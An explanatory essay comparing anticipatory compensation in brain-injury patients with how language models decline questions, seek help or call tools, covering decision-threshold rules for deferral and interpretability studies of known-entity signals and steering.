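# Abstention, help-seeking and tool choice as anticipatory compensation in AI systems

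## Anticipatory awareness in brain injury and its counterpart in AI

Anticipatory awareness is the ability to foresee, before a task begins, that one's own limitation will cause a problem in it. The term comes from the rehabilitation of people with acquired brain injury, which is brain damage that occurs after birth, for example from a stroke, a blow to the head or a tumour. Many of these people misjudge what they can still do, and a patient who does not know that their memory fails has no reason to write anything down. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag et al., 2026) reports impaired self-awareness in 30 to 50 per cent of patients with moderate to severe injuries. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* (Bivona et al., 2020) gives a range of 76 to 97 per cent after severe injury, depending on how clinicians measure it.

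AI systems also take steps to guard against their own errors. A chatbot sometimes declines a question because its answer may be wrong (abstention), asks the user for clarification or passes a decision to a person (help-seeking), or uses a calculator or search engine instead of answering unaided (tool choice). Abstention here does not include refusing harmful requests. Outwardly, this behavior resembles that of a patient who anticipates a problem and prepares for it. It is harder to establish whether anything in the system corresponds to the patient's anticipation, and clinicians faced a similar difficulty decades ago.

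### Three kinds of awareness, four kinds of compensation

Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989), in *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, distinguished three kinds of awareness that a brain injury can damage. Intellectual awareness is knowing, and being able to say, that one has a limitation. It comes in degrees. One patient admits that her memory is bad, while another also understands that she should not keep track of the family's medicines. Emergent awareness is noticing a problem caused by the limitation while it is happening. Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing the problem. Textbooks usually draw the three as a pyramid with intellectual awareness at the base. Sigala and colleagues explain that in this pyramid, emergent awareness requires intellectual awareness, and anticipatory awareness requires both.

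Crosson and colleagues also sorted compensations, the protective steps that patients take, by what triggers them. For example, a woman whose memory has been poor since a stroke has to ring the pharmacist about a new prescription. If she fetches her notebook before the call because she expects to forget the instructions, she is using anticipatory compensation, which requires anticipatory awareness. If she rings without it, realises halfway through that she has forgotten the first instruction, and asks the pharmacist to wait while she finds a pen, she is using recognition compensation, which requires emergent awareness but no foresight. Masterson, Brady and Miller (2019), in *Informational Practices of Postacute Brain Injury Patients During Personal Recovery*, describe getting patients to use these two forms of compensation as the primary focus of rehabilitation.

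She might also write down every telephone call because she and her therapist settled on that rule months ago. This is situational compensation, a step she takes by habit in every situation of a given kind, without judging whether she needs it this time. She needs only enough intellectual awareness to accept that her memory requires a rule, and she will also write down calls she would have remembered anyway. Or her daughter may put the notebook in front of her whenever the phone rings. This is external compensation, in which another person or a change to the surroundings prompts the step, and it requires no awareness from the patient. *Adapting Together* (Synovec and Berry, 2017), a guide for clinicians who treat homeless people with brain injuries, gives the example of a reminder call on the day before an appointment, which can help whatever the client's level of awareness.

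In three of these four cases, an observer could see a woman on the telephone with her notebook open from the start. A patient can compensate by habit or on prompting without foreseeing anything, so compensating behaviour alone does not prove anticipation. Murphy (2005), in *Impaired self-awareness following acquired brain injury*, illustrates the highest level of anticipatory awareness with a patient who makes up for poor memory by frequently checking a diary. Synovec and Berry illustrate a cue that demands higher awareness with a client who checks the calendar at the same time every day. Both of these standard examples could be pure routine by now. To find out, one would have to know whether the checking changes when the day ahead is harder to remember.

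Mixed cases are also common. *The efficacy of prospective memory rehabilitation plus metacognitive skills training for adults* (Fleming, Ownsworth and colleagues, 2017) describes how therapists turn a task that depends on the clock, such as taking a cake out of the oven in forty minutes, into one that depends on an event, such as a timer going off. A patient who sets the timer herself because she expects to forget shows foresight when she sets it, but the trigger forty minutes later is external, so the right label depends on which of the two moments is being classified.

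According to the orthodox view, which Fleming and colleagues state as a principle of cognitive rehabilitation, people must recognise their impairments before they can independently use a strategy for them in daily life. The results of a pilot study by Sohlberg and colleagues (1998), *Awareness intervention*, conflict with this view. As Murphy recounts it, therapists trained two people, some time after their injuries, in compensatory strategies for interrupting others less and shopping for groceries more independently. Their performance improved with no corresponding gain in awareness.

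Murphy thinks the pyramid cannot explain this finding. That seems to depend on what triggered the strategies. If it was a therapist's prompt or a list on the fridge, they count as external compensation, which patients without any awareness can use. If the two people had come to use the strategies unprompted, the finding is harder for the pyramid to explain, since even a habit was supposed to require some knowledge of the deficit. Two cases are weak evidence for or against the pyramid, but they show that training can improve what someone does without changing what they know about themselves.

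### An objection to the pyramid

Toglia and Kirk (2000) argued that a hierarchy is too simple to describe what patients show. They instead centred their model on the distinction between the knowledge a person has before a task and the awareness that becomes active during it. *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness* (Toglia and Goverover, 2022) calls these general and online awareness. General awareness consists of beliefs about oneself in long-term memory and is fairly stable. Online awareness varies with the task, its familiarity and the person's mood, among other things. When results repeatedly differ from what the person expected, online awareness changes first, and general awareness slowly follows.

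Intellectual awareness belongs to the general side of this distinction. Emergent and anticipatory awareness are both online, because foreseeing a difficulty means appraising a particular task at a particular moment. In Toglia and Kirk's account, online awareness does not require general awareness. A patient might correctly judge that a certain recipe is beyond her today without being able to describe her deficits well. Conversely, some patients list their difficulties in an interview and then start work as if they had none.

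The evidence is mixed on how closely people's knowledge of their own abilities is related to their awareness in a particular task. Toglia and Goverover reviewed 54 articles, 13 of which measured both. In people with traumatic brain injury, O'Keeffe and colleagues found that this knowledge did not correlate with emergent or anticipatory awareness, and other teams found the same in Huntington's disease, bipolar disorder and aphasia. Dockree and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who judged their daily functioning more accurately also noticed more of their own errors in laboratory tasks.

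The null results are hard to reconcile with a strict pyramid, but only two of the studies assessed general and online awareness in relation to the same activity. If researchers ask a patient about his social life and then test him on an abstract attention task, a mismatch may reflect the change of subject as much as any gap between knowledge and monitoring. Toglia is also an author of both the theory and the review, so the review is not independent of the theory. The safest reading is that a patient can have one kind of awareness without the other, and that nobody has yet measured well how often this happens.

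### Testing foresight by performance

An interview about a patient's difficulties, held away from any task, measures general awareness at best. Toglia and Goverover do not count the widely used Self-Regulation Skills Interview as a measure of online awareness, because patients answer its questions about anticipation outside any activity. To test anticipation, a clinician has to give the patient a task, ask how they expect to do, and then watch them do it.

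*Interrater Reliability of the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test* (Mahoney, Alvarado and Mendonca, 2025) studies a test built this way. In one task, the patient chooses four objects out of ten and puts them away where they belong in the home or hospital room. In the other, the patient sorts three medications for the week by following the labels on the bottles. Before each task, the therapist asks how easy or difficult it will be and which parts will cause trouble. While the patient works, the therapist asks how it is going. The therapist then rates each level of awareness based on the patient's answers and observed performance. The first task relies more on movement and the second more on thinking, so the test can show when a patient foresees trouble from a weak arm but not from a weak memory.

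Ten therapists scored videos of three patients and agreed very closely. The lowest intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.96. However, that figure is for the average of all ten therapists' scores, and a single therapist's scores in a clinic will be less reliable. Three patients is also a very small sample, and all of them had to show intellectual awareness to take part. Agreement between therapists also does not show whether the scores measure real foresight.

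In an earlier study (2001), Abreu and colleagues tested whether awareness is hierarchical and found no evidence that it is. Before each of four tasks, they asked patients how well they would do and counted the answer as intellectual awareness. For anticipatory awareness, they asked how performance on the task might affect the patient's ability to live independently, work and have fun. Murphy objects that the labels are the wrong way round, because predicting one's performance on an upcoming task is close to the definition of anticipation, and a question about work and fun is too vague to measure it. She also objects that the researchers asked about emergent awareness after the task, when patients may have forgotten errors they noticed during it. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the pyramid.

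Predictions also have to be compared with results on both easy and hard tasks. A patient who expects trouble with everything will seem to have accurate awareness if she is tested only on hard tasks. Awareness itself can also vary with difficulty. Rotenberg-Shpigelman and colleagues, whose work Toglia and Goverover include, found that anticipatory and emergent awareness were significantly more impaired in complex activities of daily life than in basic self-care.

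### Two ways of teaching a diary

If foresight helps beyond habit, patients who learn to monitor themselves should compensate better than patients who learn only the routine. *Memory remediation in long-term acquired brain injury* (Ownsworth and McFarland, 1999) compared two ways of training people to use a diary. One group learned diary use as a task-specific skill, and the other learned it together with self-instruction, a method that draws on self-awareness and self-regulation. During the treatment phase, the second group made diary entries more consistently, reported fewer memory problems and rated the treatment more favourably.

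The comparison was small, with ten people in each group according to Fleming and colleagues. The advantage applies to the treatment phase, so it does not show how either group fared after the sessions stopped. Two of the three outcomes are the patients' own reports, and a patient who enjoyed the richer programme might also feel that his memory had improved. Ownsworth and McFarland did find self-reports of everyday memory relatively accurate in this sample, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

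The study gives some reason to teach self-monitoring along with the diary, but it does not show that the patients in the better group opened their diaries because they foresaw forgetting something in particular. We would expect consistent diary entries from a person with an excellent habit as well as from one with good foresight.

### Language models and their confidence signals

The AI systems discussed here are mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building an answer one token at a time.

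Developers first pre-train such a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pre-trained model continues text fluently but is not yet a reliable assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example conversations and rewards for outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Post-training matters here because developers can directly reward the words "I don't know". A disposition to decline, ask or use tools that is learned in training is a trained policy. It may depend on the system's actual chance of success, or only on the kind of question for which that behaviour was rewarded.

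A tool call also works through text. The model writes a passage in an agreed format, such as a search query between two markers. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the search, and adds the results to the text the model processes next.

To judge whether a system declined or called a tool at the right moments, researchers need to know its unaided competence, which is how reliably it gets a given item right without help. They measure it by testing. If a model answers the same question 20 times without tools and is right 13 times, its unaided competence on that question is about 65 per cent. A confidence signal is anything in or from the model that carries information about its chance of being right without help. Examples are the probability the network assigns to its answer, the numbers inside the network, and a percentage the model writes when a user asks how sure it is.

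Such signals can be good in two separate respects. Write *c*(*x*) for the confidence that a signal assigns to item *x*. The signal has good calibration if estimated and actual success rates agree: among items where *c*(*x*) is about 0.7, the system gets about 70 per cent right, and likewise at other levels. Discrimination is how well *c*(*x*) separates the items the system gets right from those it gets wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one item the system got right and one it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

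AUROC = P(*c*(right) > *c*(wrong)) + ½ P(*c*(right) = *c*(wrong))

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A confidence signal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right. A signal of 0.6 on every question is perfectly calibrated over the set, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help the system decide which questions to decline. It is like the patient who expects the same trouble everywhere. A signal of 0.99 on the 60 questions the system gets right and 0.98 on the 40 it gets wrong is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1. If a developer sets the threshold (the confidence below which the system declines, asks for help or uses a tool) at 0.985, the system will withhold exactly the 40 wrong answers.

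Murphy remarks that clinicians can only infer awareness from what people say and do. Researchers who work on language models can also read all of a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict something about the system, such as whether the answer it is about to give will be right. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the network in readable form, but it may not influence what the model does, much as a scan might reveal activity that plays no part in a patient's decisions.

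To test whether an internal pattern influences a model's behaviour, researchers use steering. They alter the activations while the network runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, and look for a change in the output. If pushing the activations towards a pattern associated with low confidence makes the model decline questions it had been answering, that is evidence that the pattern plays a causal role. The evidence is imperfect because the same pattern may carry other things, such as a general tendency towards cautious wording.

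### The four compensations in AI systems

Crosson's classification of compensation by its trigger applies fairly directly to AI systems. The output may be the same in every row of the table below, so the last column gives the kind of observation that would favour each reading.

| Compensation | Example in an AI system | Observation in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | A model declines a question because a signal, present before the attempt, marks it as one the model will probably get wrong | Declining follows the model's own failures, item by item |
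| Recognition | A model works through a long multiplication, reaches two results that disagree, and then calls a calculator | The change of course comes after the discrepancy and does not occur without one |
| Situational | A model searches the web for every question about recent events | It searches even where it would have answered correctly unaided |
| External | An operator's instruction demands a search before each answer, or a router sends all arithmetic to a calculator | The behaviour stops when someone removes the instruction or the router |

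A router is a separate program that reads each request and passes it to one of several models or tools. If a router sends a hard legal question to a stronger model because tests have shown that the weaker one fails on such questions, somebody or something has foreseen the failure, but the weaker model has not. Similarly, it is the daughter with the notebook who knows about her mother's memory problems. Routing may count as anticipatory if the system is taken to be the whole product, but it is external to the model inside.

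The line between anticipatory and situational compensation will be the hardest to draw. A model might answer a question about the mayor of a capital city but decline the same question about a small village. It may have detected that it lacks this particular name, or it may be following a rule from post-training to say "I don't know" about obscure places, even when it could have named the mayor. Anyone reading the two questions can guess which is harder, so a model can make the same guess without any information about itself. Self-knowledge here means information a system has about its own chance of success, beyond what the question alone reveals, that it can use in choosing what to do.

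The comparison between patients and models is functional. Calling a model's step anticipatory means that a signal of likely failure triggered it before the attempt, and does not assume that the model has subjective experience or an injury. Patients develop awareness partly by comparing how they manage familiar tasks now with how they managed them before, but a language model has no earlier, more capable version of itself to compare against. Its weights also don't normally change during use. A patient who burns dinner three times may come to see that she needs a timer, whereas a model that fails at a task starts the next conversation unchanged unless developers retrain it or the surrounding software has recorded the failure.

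Toglia and Kirk's distinction still has a fair counterpart in AI. Training leaves dispositions and general descriptions in a model's weights, including stated limitations, which are the claims in its output about what it cannot do or does not know. These differ from what the network computes when it receives a particular question. A model could therefore be good at declining questions it would answer wrongly but very bad at describing its weaknesses in general.

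## When declining, asking or using a tool is the right choice

A system that declines every question makes no errors but is useless, while one that never declines saves its users work but passes all its mistakes on to them. The right amount of caution is somewhere in between, and it depends on how likely the system is to be right, how much harm its errors would do, and how much time and other resources help would take. Without working that out, nobody can tell whether a model that hands over a third of its work is careful or wasteful.

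### The threshold rule

Suppose a lender lets a language model decide on loan applications, with the option of passing any application to an employee. Let *p* be the model's unaided competence on one application, its chance of getting that decision right. If the model acts and is wrong, the lender bears a cost *w*. If the model hands the application over, the lender pays *h* for the employee's time. Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*, and it is the cheaper option when

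(1 − *p*)*w* < *h*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *h*/*w*.

If an error is four times as bad as handing over, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 if an error is twice as bad, and 0.98 if it is fifty times as bad. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply this rule to language models that can escalate decisions to a person. They prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected loss if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate.

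Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the lender just needs to judge how many handovers would cost as much as one bad loan. The rule also includes no cost for errors after a handover, which amounts to assuming that the employee is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju can assume this because they define the right answer as whatever the human would have chosen. If the helper is a doctor or a search engine, whose errors can matter, the calculation has to include the helper's accuracy.

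### When the helper can be wrong

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, use a quiz in which a correct answer earns one point, whoever supplies it, and a wrong one earns nothing. The model can answer alone or consult an expert who is right with probability *a*. Consulting costs a fee *c*, even if the expert turns out to be wrong. (Here *c* is a price, not the confidence *c*(*x*) of the previous section.) Answering alone earns *p* points on average and consulting earns *a* − *c*, so the model should consult if

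*a* − *c* > *p*.

If the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the fee is 0.1 points, the model should consult the expert when its own chance of being right is below 0.7. At 0.75, the expert is still more accurate, but only by 0.05, which is less than the fee. If the fee is above one point, consulting is always a mistake, because even a correct answer from the expert leaves the model with fewer points than a wrong answer of its own.

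The threshold rule and the consultation rule are two cases of one formula. If an error carries a penalty *w* whoever makes it, handing over has an expected loss of *h* + (1 − *a*)*w*, where *h* is the fixed loss from handing over and *a* is the helper's chance of being right. Acting has a lower expected loss when the system's own chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *a* − *h*/*w*. Setting *a* to 1, for an infallible helper, gives the threshold rule. Setting *w* to one point and *h* to the fee gives the consultation rule.

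The same formula covers tools and clarifying questions if *a* is the chance of a right answer after getting help. For a calculator, *a* accounts for the risk that the model enters the wrong sum. For a question to the user, the fee is the user's time and patience. Suppose a model with a calculator gets 99 per cent of sums right and each call carries a fee of 0.01 points. It should then call the calculator whenever its chance of being right without it is below 0.98. A model that calls it for every sum, however easy, loses at most 0.02 points on any of them. When help is reliable and the fee is small, situational compensation (using help every time, by habit) is almost as good as judging each case, and a developer has little reason to train anything subtler.

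Whether a model should ask for help also depends on whose mistakes are penalised. In a variant of the quiz, You and colleagues deduct no points for consulting the expert but *x* points for a wrong answer that the model gives alone. Answering alone is then worth *p* − *x*(1 − *p*), and with an expert of accuracy 0.8 the model should consult if *p* is below (0.8 + *x*)/(1 + *x*). For a deduction of one point, that threshold is 0.9. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time should therefore consult an expert who is right only 80 per cent of the time, because the expert's errors lose no points, even though consulting makes the final answers less accurate.

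### From cheque readers to learning to defer

These calculations are much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, analysed machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. In his paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the machine can either name a character or reject it as unreadable. Chow assigned the lowest penalty to a correct reading, a higher one to a rejection and the highest to a misreading, and derived the procedure with the lowest expected penalty. Engineers now use the name "Chow's rule" for a rule from a 1970 paper, which is to reject whenever the probability of error exceeds a fixed level. If the penalty for an error is one unit, that level equals the penalty for a rejection, as in the threshold rule.

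Researchers call this extra decision the reject option. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that rejecting is only worthwhile if its penalty is smaller than the expected penalty for a random guess. With two possible answers, a random guess is wrong half the time, so a system should never reject if the penalty for rejecting is more than half the penalty for an error.

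Often nobody can assign a numerical loss to a rejection. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes situations in which the limit is how fast someone can process the rejected cases. For example, a clinic may have enough specialists to read fifty scans a day, so the question is which fifty to send them. Others may want to cap the error rate among the answered cases and answer as many as they can within that limit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all of these problems have the same kind of solution: rank the cases by expected loss, answer those below a cut-off and reject the rest. The loss assigned to a rejection, or the quota, determines only where the cut-off goes. Ties at the cut-off may have to be settled by chance.

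However, the reject option assigns the same penalty to every handover. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody usually has to decide the rejected cases, and that this person is better at some than at others. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma does badly on tumours without pigment and has learned to pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, the model should classify them itself, even though its predictions are uncertain. In their alternative, learning to defer, developers train the model to get the best result from model and doctor together. They also proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the helper's expected loss is the same on every example.

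Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when help is free and all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. A model with a 90 per cent chance of being right should defer to an expert with a 98 per cent chance, but a model with a 55 per cent chance should not defer to one with a 45 per cent chance. The model's confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether it should ask for help. Later work, reviewed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends the method to several experts. If each expert charges a fee, the model should compare its own chance of being right with the highest value of accuracy minus fee among the experts.

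Mozannar and Sontag add that developers should train the model and its deferral policy together, because a small model trained to handle every case may waste its limited capacity on those the expert would handle anyway. By this reasoning, a model's poor unaided competence in some area may reflect a sensible division of labour, as long as the model hands those cases over.

### The estimate and the threshold

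Each of these choices depends on an estimate of *p*, which the system has to get from some confidence signal, and a threshold for comparison. Either can be wrong, and the resulting mistakes may look exactly the same.

If an error is four times as bad as a handover, a system should act only when its chance of being right is at least 0.75. One system uses this threshold but overestimates its chances by 0.10 throughout, so it acts on a case with a true chance of 0.70, which it estimates at 0.80. Another estimates its chances perfectly but uses a threshold of 0.65. Both act on every case with a true chance between 0.65 and 0.75, when they should hand it over, so their records match case by case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, a constant bias in the estimate has the same effect as moving the threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. The remedies differ, though,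 because the overconfident system needs better information about its own accuracy, while the other needs to give errors more weight.

An experimenter has to keep one factor fixed to tell the two faults apart. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do this by stating an accuracy figure with each case, for example that a simple statistical rule gets 91 per cent of such cases right. They vary the figure and find the level at which the model hands over half the time, which they take as its threshold. Then they leave the figure out and look up which stated accuracy would have produced the handover rate they observe. That accuracy is the model's implied estimate of itself. They found that the estimate and the threshold were largely independent across eight models.

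The method works only if the model accepts the stated figure and uses the same threshold when no figure is given. If the model acts on a lower figure than the one stated, its threshold will seem higher than it is. You et al. instead measure confidence in a separate prompt that doesn't mention help, then change the terms of consultation while holding that measurement fixed.

A constant bias is the simplest fault, but bias can also vary by topic. If a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about cooking, no single threshold suits both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Hendrickx and colleagues mention the alternative of recalibrating the estimates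 until one threshold works everywhere. Neither method helps much if the signal doesn't distinguish well between correct and incorrect answers.

How good the estimate has to be therefore depends on who sets the threshold. If a developer can choose it by testing, the estimate needs only good discrimination, because Franc and colleagues' solution uses only the order of the cases. If a model is instructed to treat an error as four times as bad as a handover, it has to compare its estimate with 0.75 itself, so the estimate must also be calibrated.

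Small misjudgements do little harm near the threshold. Acting on the case with a true chance of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 handovers, compared with 1 for handing it over, so the mistake adds a loss of only a fifth of a handover. Mistakes far from the threshold do more harm, and a rough estimate can avoid many of them.

### Three systems that decline equally often

Suppose a system would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so the system should answer when *p* is above 0.5. If it answers everything, it scores 60 − 40 = 20.

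Suppose three versions of this system each decline 40 questions. The first picks them at random. The second follows a topic rule and declines all 40 questions about small villages, 28 of which it would have got wrong. The third declines exactly the 40 questions it would have got wrong. The table gives expected values for the random version. Each version's AUROC is calculated by treating its choice to answer or decline as a two-level confidence signal.

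| Which 40 questions it declines | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 36 | 24 | 12 | 0.50 |
| All questions on one topic | 48 | 12 | 36 | 0.75 |
| Exactly its own failures | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1.00 |

All three decline 40 per cent of the time, so a report that a model "declines when unsure" in 40 per cent of cases does not show which of them it resembles. Declining at random is 8 points worse than never declining, because it discards more right answers than wrong ones.

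The topic rule's performance is halfway between random declining and perfect selection, and the rule requires no information about the system beyond the question itself. The system is right on 12 of the 40 village questions (0.3) and 48 of the 60 others (0.8). Using these two rates as confidence estimates would do fairly well on the usual measures, with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.75. Because 0.3 is below 0.5 and 0.8 is above it, declining every village question and answering the rest is the best policy possible without looking more closely at the individual questions.

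Developers can test for a weak spot and then train the model to decline, ask or use a tool when it comes up. Crude rules also do well outside invented examples. In experiments by You and colleagues, a routing rule that used a single accuracy figure for each model scored about as well as one that used a separate confidence for every question.

### Four questions for the evidence

A good score, then, does not reveal how a system made its choices. What would?

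The first thing to check is whether the choice tracks the system's own competence. The topic rule and perfect selection differ most clearly within the topic. A system that follows the rule declines the 12 village questions it would have got right along with the 28 it would have got wrong. To detect self-knowledge, researchers need questions that look equally hard from the outside, only some of which this particular system can answer.

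A system could pass that test and still choose badly, because the right threshold depends on the circumstances. If free help improves from 60 to 95 per cent accuracy, the threshold below which the system should ask rises from 0.60 to 0.95, even though its own competence has not changed. Checking whether its choices follow the value of help therefore requires a separate test that changes the helper, the fee or the penalty for an error while keeping the questions the same.

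The formulas also leave out timing. Chow's machine scores an input against every possible character before deciding whether to reject it, and in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's set-up the model makes its prediction before it decides whether to escalate. Both are closer to detecting a problem than to anticipating one. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish such designs from a separate filter that screens each case before the predictor receives it. Such a filter can catch inputs unlike anything in the training data, but it is poorly suited to catching ambiguous ones because it has no information about how the predictor handles them. The order hardly matters when a system answers a quiz question, but when it sends emails or deletes files, an estimate available only after the attempt may come too late.

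Finally, the system's choice can be checked against its stated confidence, although the rules do not require it to state any. This comparison depends on the threshold for answering. A model that writes that it is 90 per cent sure is right to hand the case over if an error is twenty times as bad as a handover, because the threshold is then 0.95. If the threshold should be 0.75 and help is no better than usual, the same handover means that either the model is applying the wrong threshold or the percentage it wrote is not the estimate behind its choice.

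## The view that systems act on an internal estimate of their own competence

On this view, a language model declines a question because a signal inside the network indicates that its answer would probably be wrong. Supporters see that signal as a by-product of pre-training. A network that has processed thousands of sentences about Michael Jordan puts nearly all its probability on one continuation of "Michael Jordan plays", but after an unfamiliar name it spreads the probability over many sports. That difference exists before anyone rewards the model for writing "I don't know". Post-training then only has to connect low confidence to declining, asking for help or calling a tool. If this is right, such choices are anticipatory compensation, and the threshold rule describes fairly literally how the model makes them.

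### Training a model to predict its own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first large study of such estimates. The researchers had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If it answered a question correctly 20 times, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a training set. They gave the network an extra output and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". The network computes it at the last token of the question, before writing any answer, so its timing is consistent with foresight.

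On new trivia questions, the P(IK) of the largest model, with 52 billion weights, was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Some of this ability carried over to tasks outside the training set. The AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing short programs, 0.62 for school maths problems and 0.61 for completing stories. Calibration was often poor on these tasks, mostly because the model was underconfident. When the researchers added arithmetic, programs and stories to the training, the AUROC for school maths problems rose to 0.75, although the training included no problems of that kind.

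P(IK) also depended on information supplied with the question. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the researchers had never trained P(IK) on questions with articles attached. For maths problems, P(IK) was higher after a good hint than after a wrong one, and it fell after a hint for a different problem.

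Kadavath and colleagues recognised that these results could also reflect how hard questions are in general. To look for a signal specific to each model, they compared two models, A and B, with the same design and about the same ability but different pre-training text, on questions that only one of them got right. On the questions only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the questions only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident on the questions it alone got right, but only by about six percentage points. This is a hard test, because a question that only one of two similar models gets right is likely to be borderline for both. Even so, with a threshold of 0.5, both models would have declined most questions of either kind if the scores were spread evenly around these averages.

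In a second test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. Training from A's weights and training from B's weights predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's successes, training from B's weights gave 0.872 and training from A's gave 0.846. Most of what P(IK) captures is thus available to another model that processes the same question, and only a small part is specific to the model itself.

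The researchers trained the whole network to produce P(IK), but the models in these experiments never used this prediction to decide whether to answer. To show that ordinary models act on an estimate like this, one has to find the estimate in a model not trained to report it, then test whether changing it changes the model's behavior.

### A default response that recognition suppresses

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Many of these patterns correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

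The researchers tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. In all four categories, one pattern was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the first responded to the film title "12 Angry Men" and the second to the invented title "20 Angry Men".

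They then added these patterns to the activations of the chat version of the smaller model. With the unknown-name pattern added, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Modifying the network so it could no longer produce this pattern made it decline much less often. The model had previously declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with the known-name pattern added, it invented facts about him. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

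Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in the pre-trained model, before post-training had taught it to decline anything, and the same patterns controlled whether the chat model declined. This detail helps the internal-estimate view most, because it is what one would expect if post-training connected an existing signal to a new response.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. One group of internal patterns, active for any question, leads Claude to say that it has too little information. When the question concerns something familiar, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" pattern suppresses this default and Claude answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, does not trigger the suppression, so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer"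 patterns, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess.

This mechanism also explains a common error, which occurs when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Recognizing the name may still suppress the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. Similarly, a patient might wrongly expect no trouble with a new recipe because she is in her own kitchen.

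Such errors suggest that the mechanism estimates whether the model recognizes a name, which is a coarser measure than whether it can answer a particular question. A model may be able to say which team a player joined but not where he went to school, and a signal that depends only on the player's name would be the same for both questions. Ferrando and colleagues note that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts and may not extend to other forms of self-knowledge.

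They also found a signal more closely related to competence. Among questions that a small Gemma chat model answered, the activity of one pattern just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same pattern is active on news reports in which the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general, including information the model lacks. But the researchers had excluded every question the model declined, so this signal had not been enough to stop the model from giving these wrong answers.

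The steering experiments are less conclusive than they look, because the interventions were very strong. The added pattern was about twice the size of the activations it was added to. Anthropic's team also had to push the patterns well beyond their natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name patterns was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Moreover, Ferrando and colleagues showed that the unknown-name pattern reduces how much later parts of the network attend to the name when retrieving facts about it. A steered model may therefore decline because it can no longer retrieve the fact, not because it has a false estimate of its ability.

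*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeats the steering on 400 questions about unknown names. Adding the pattern raised the number of declined questions from 132 to 316, with increases in all four categories. However, about a third of the increase consisted of replies that rejected the question's premise, for example by claiming that the person or film did not exist. Such replies protect the user from an invented date of birth, but they make a claim that may be false instead of admitting ignorance.

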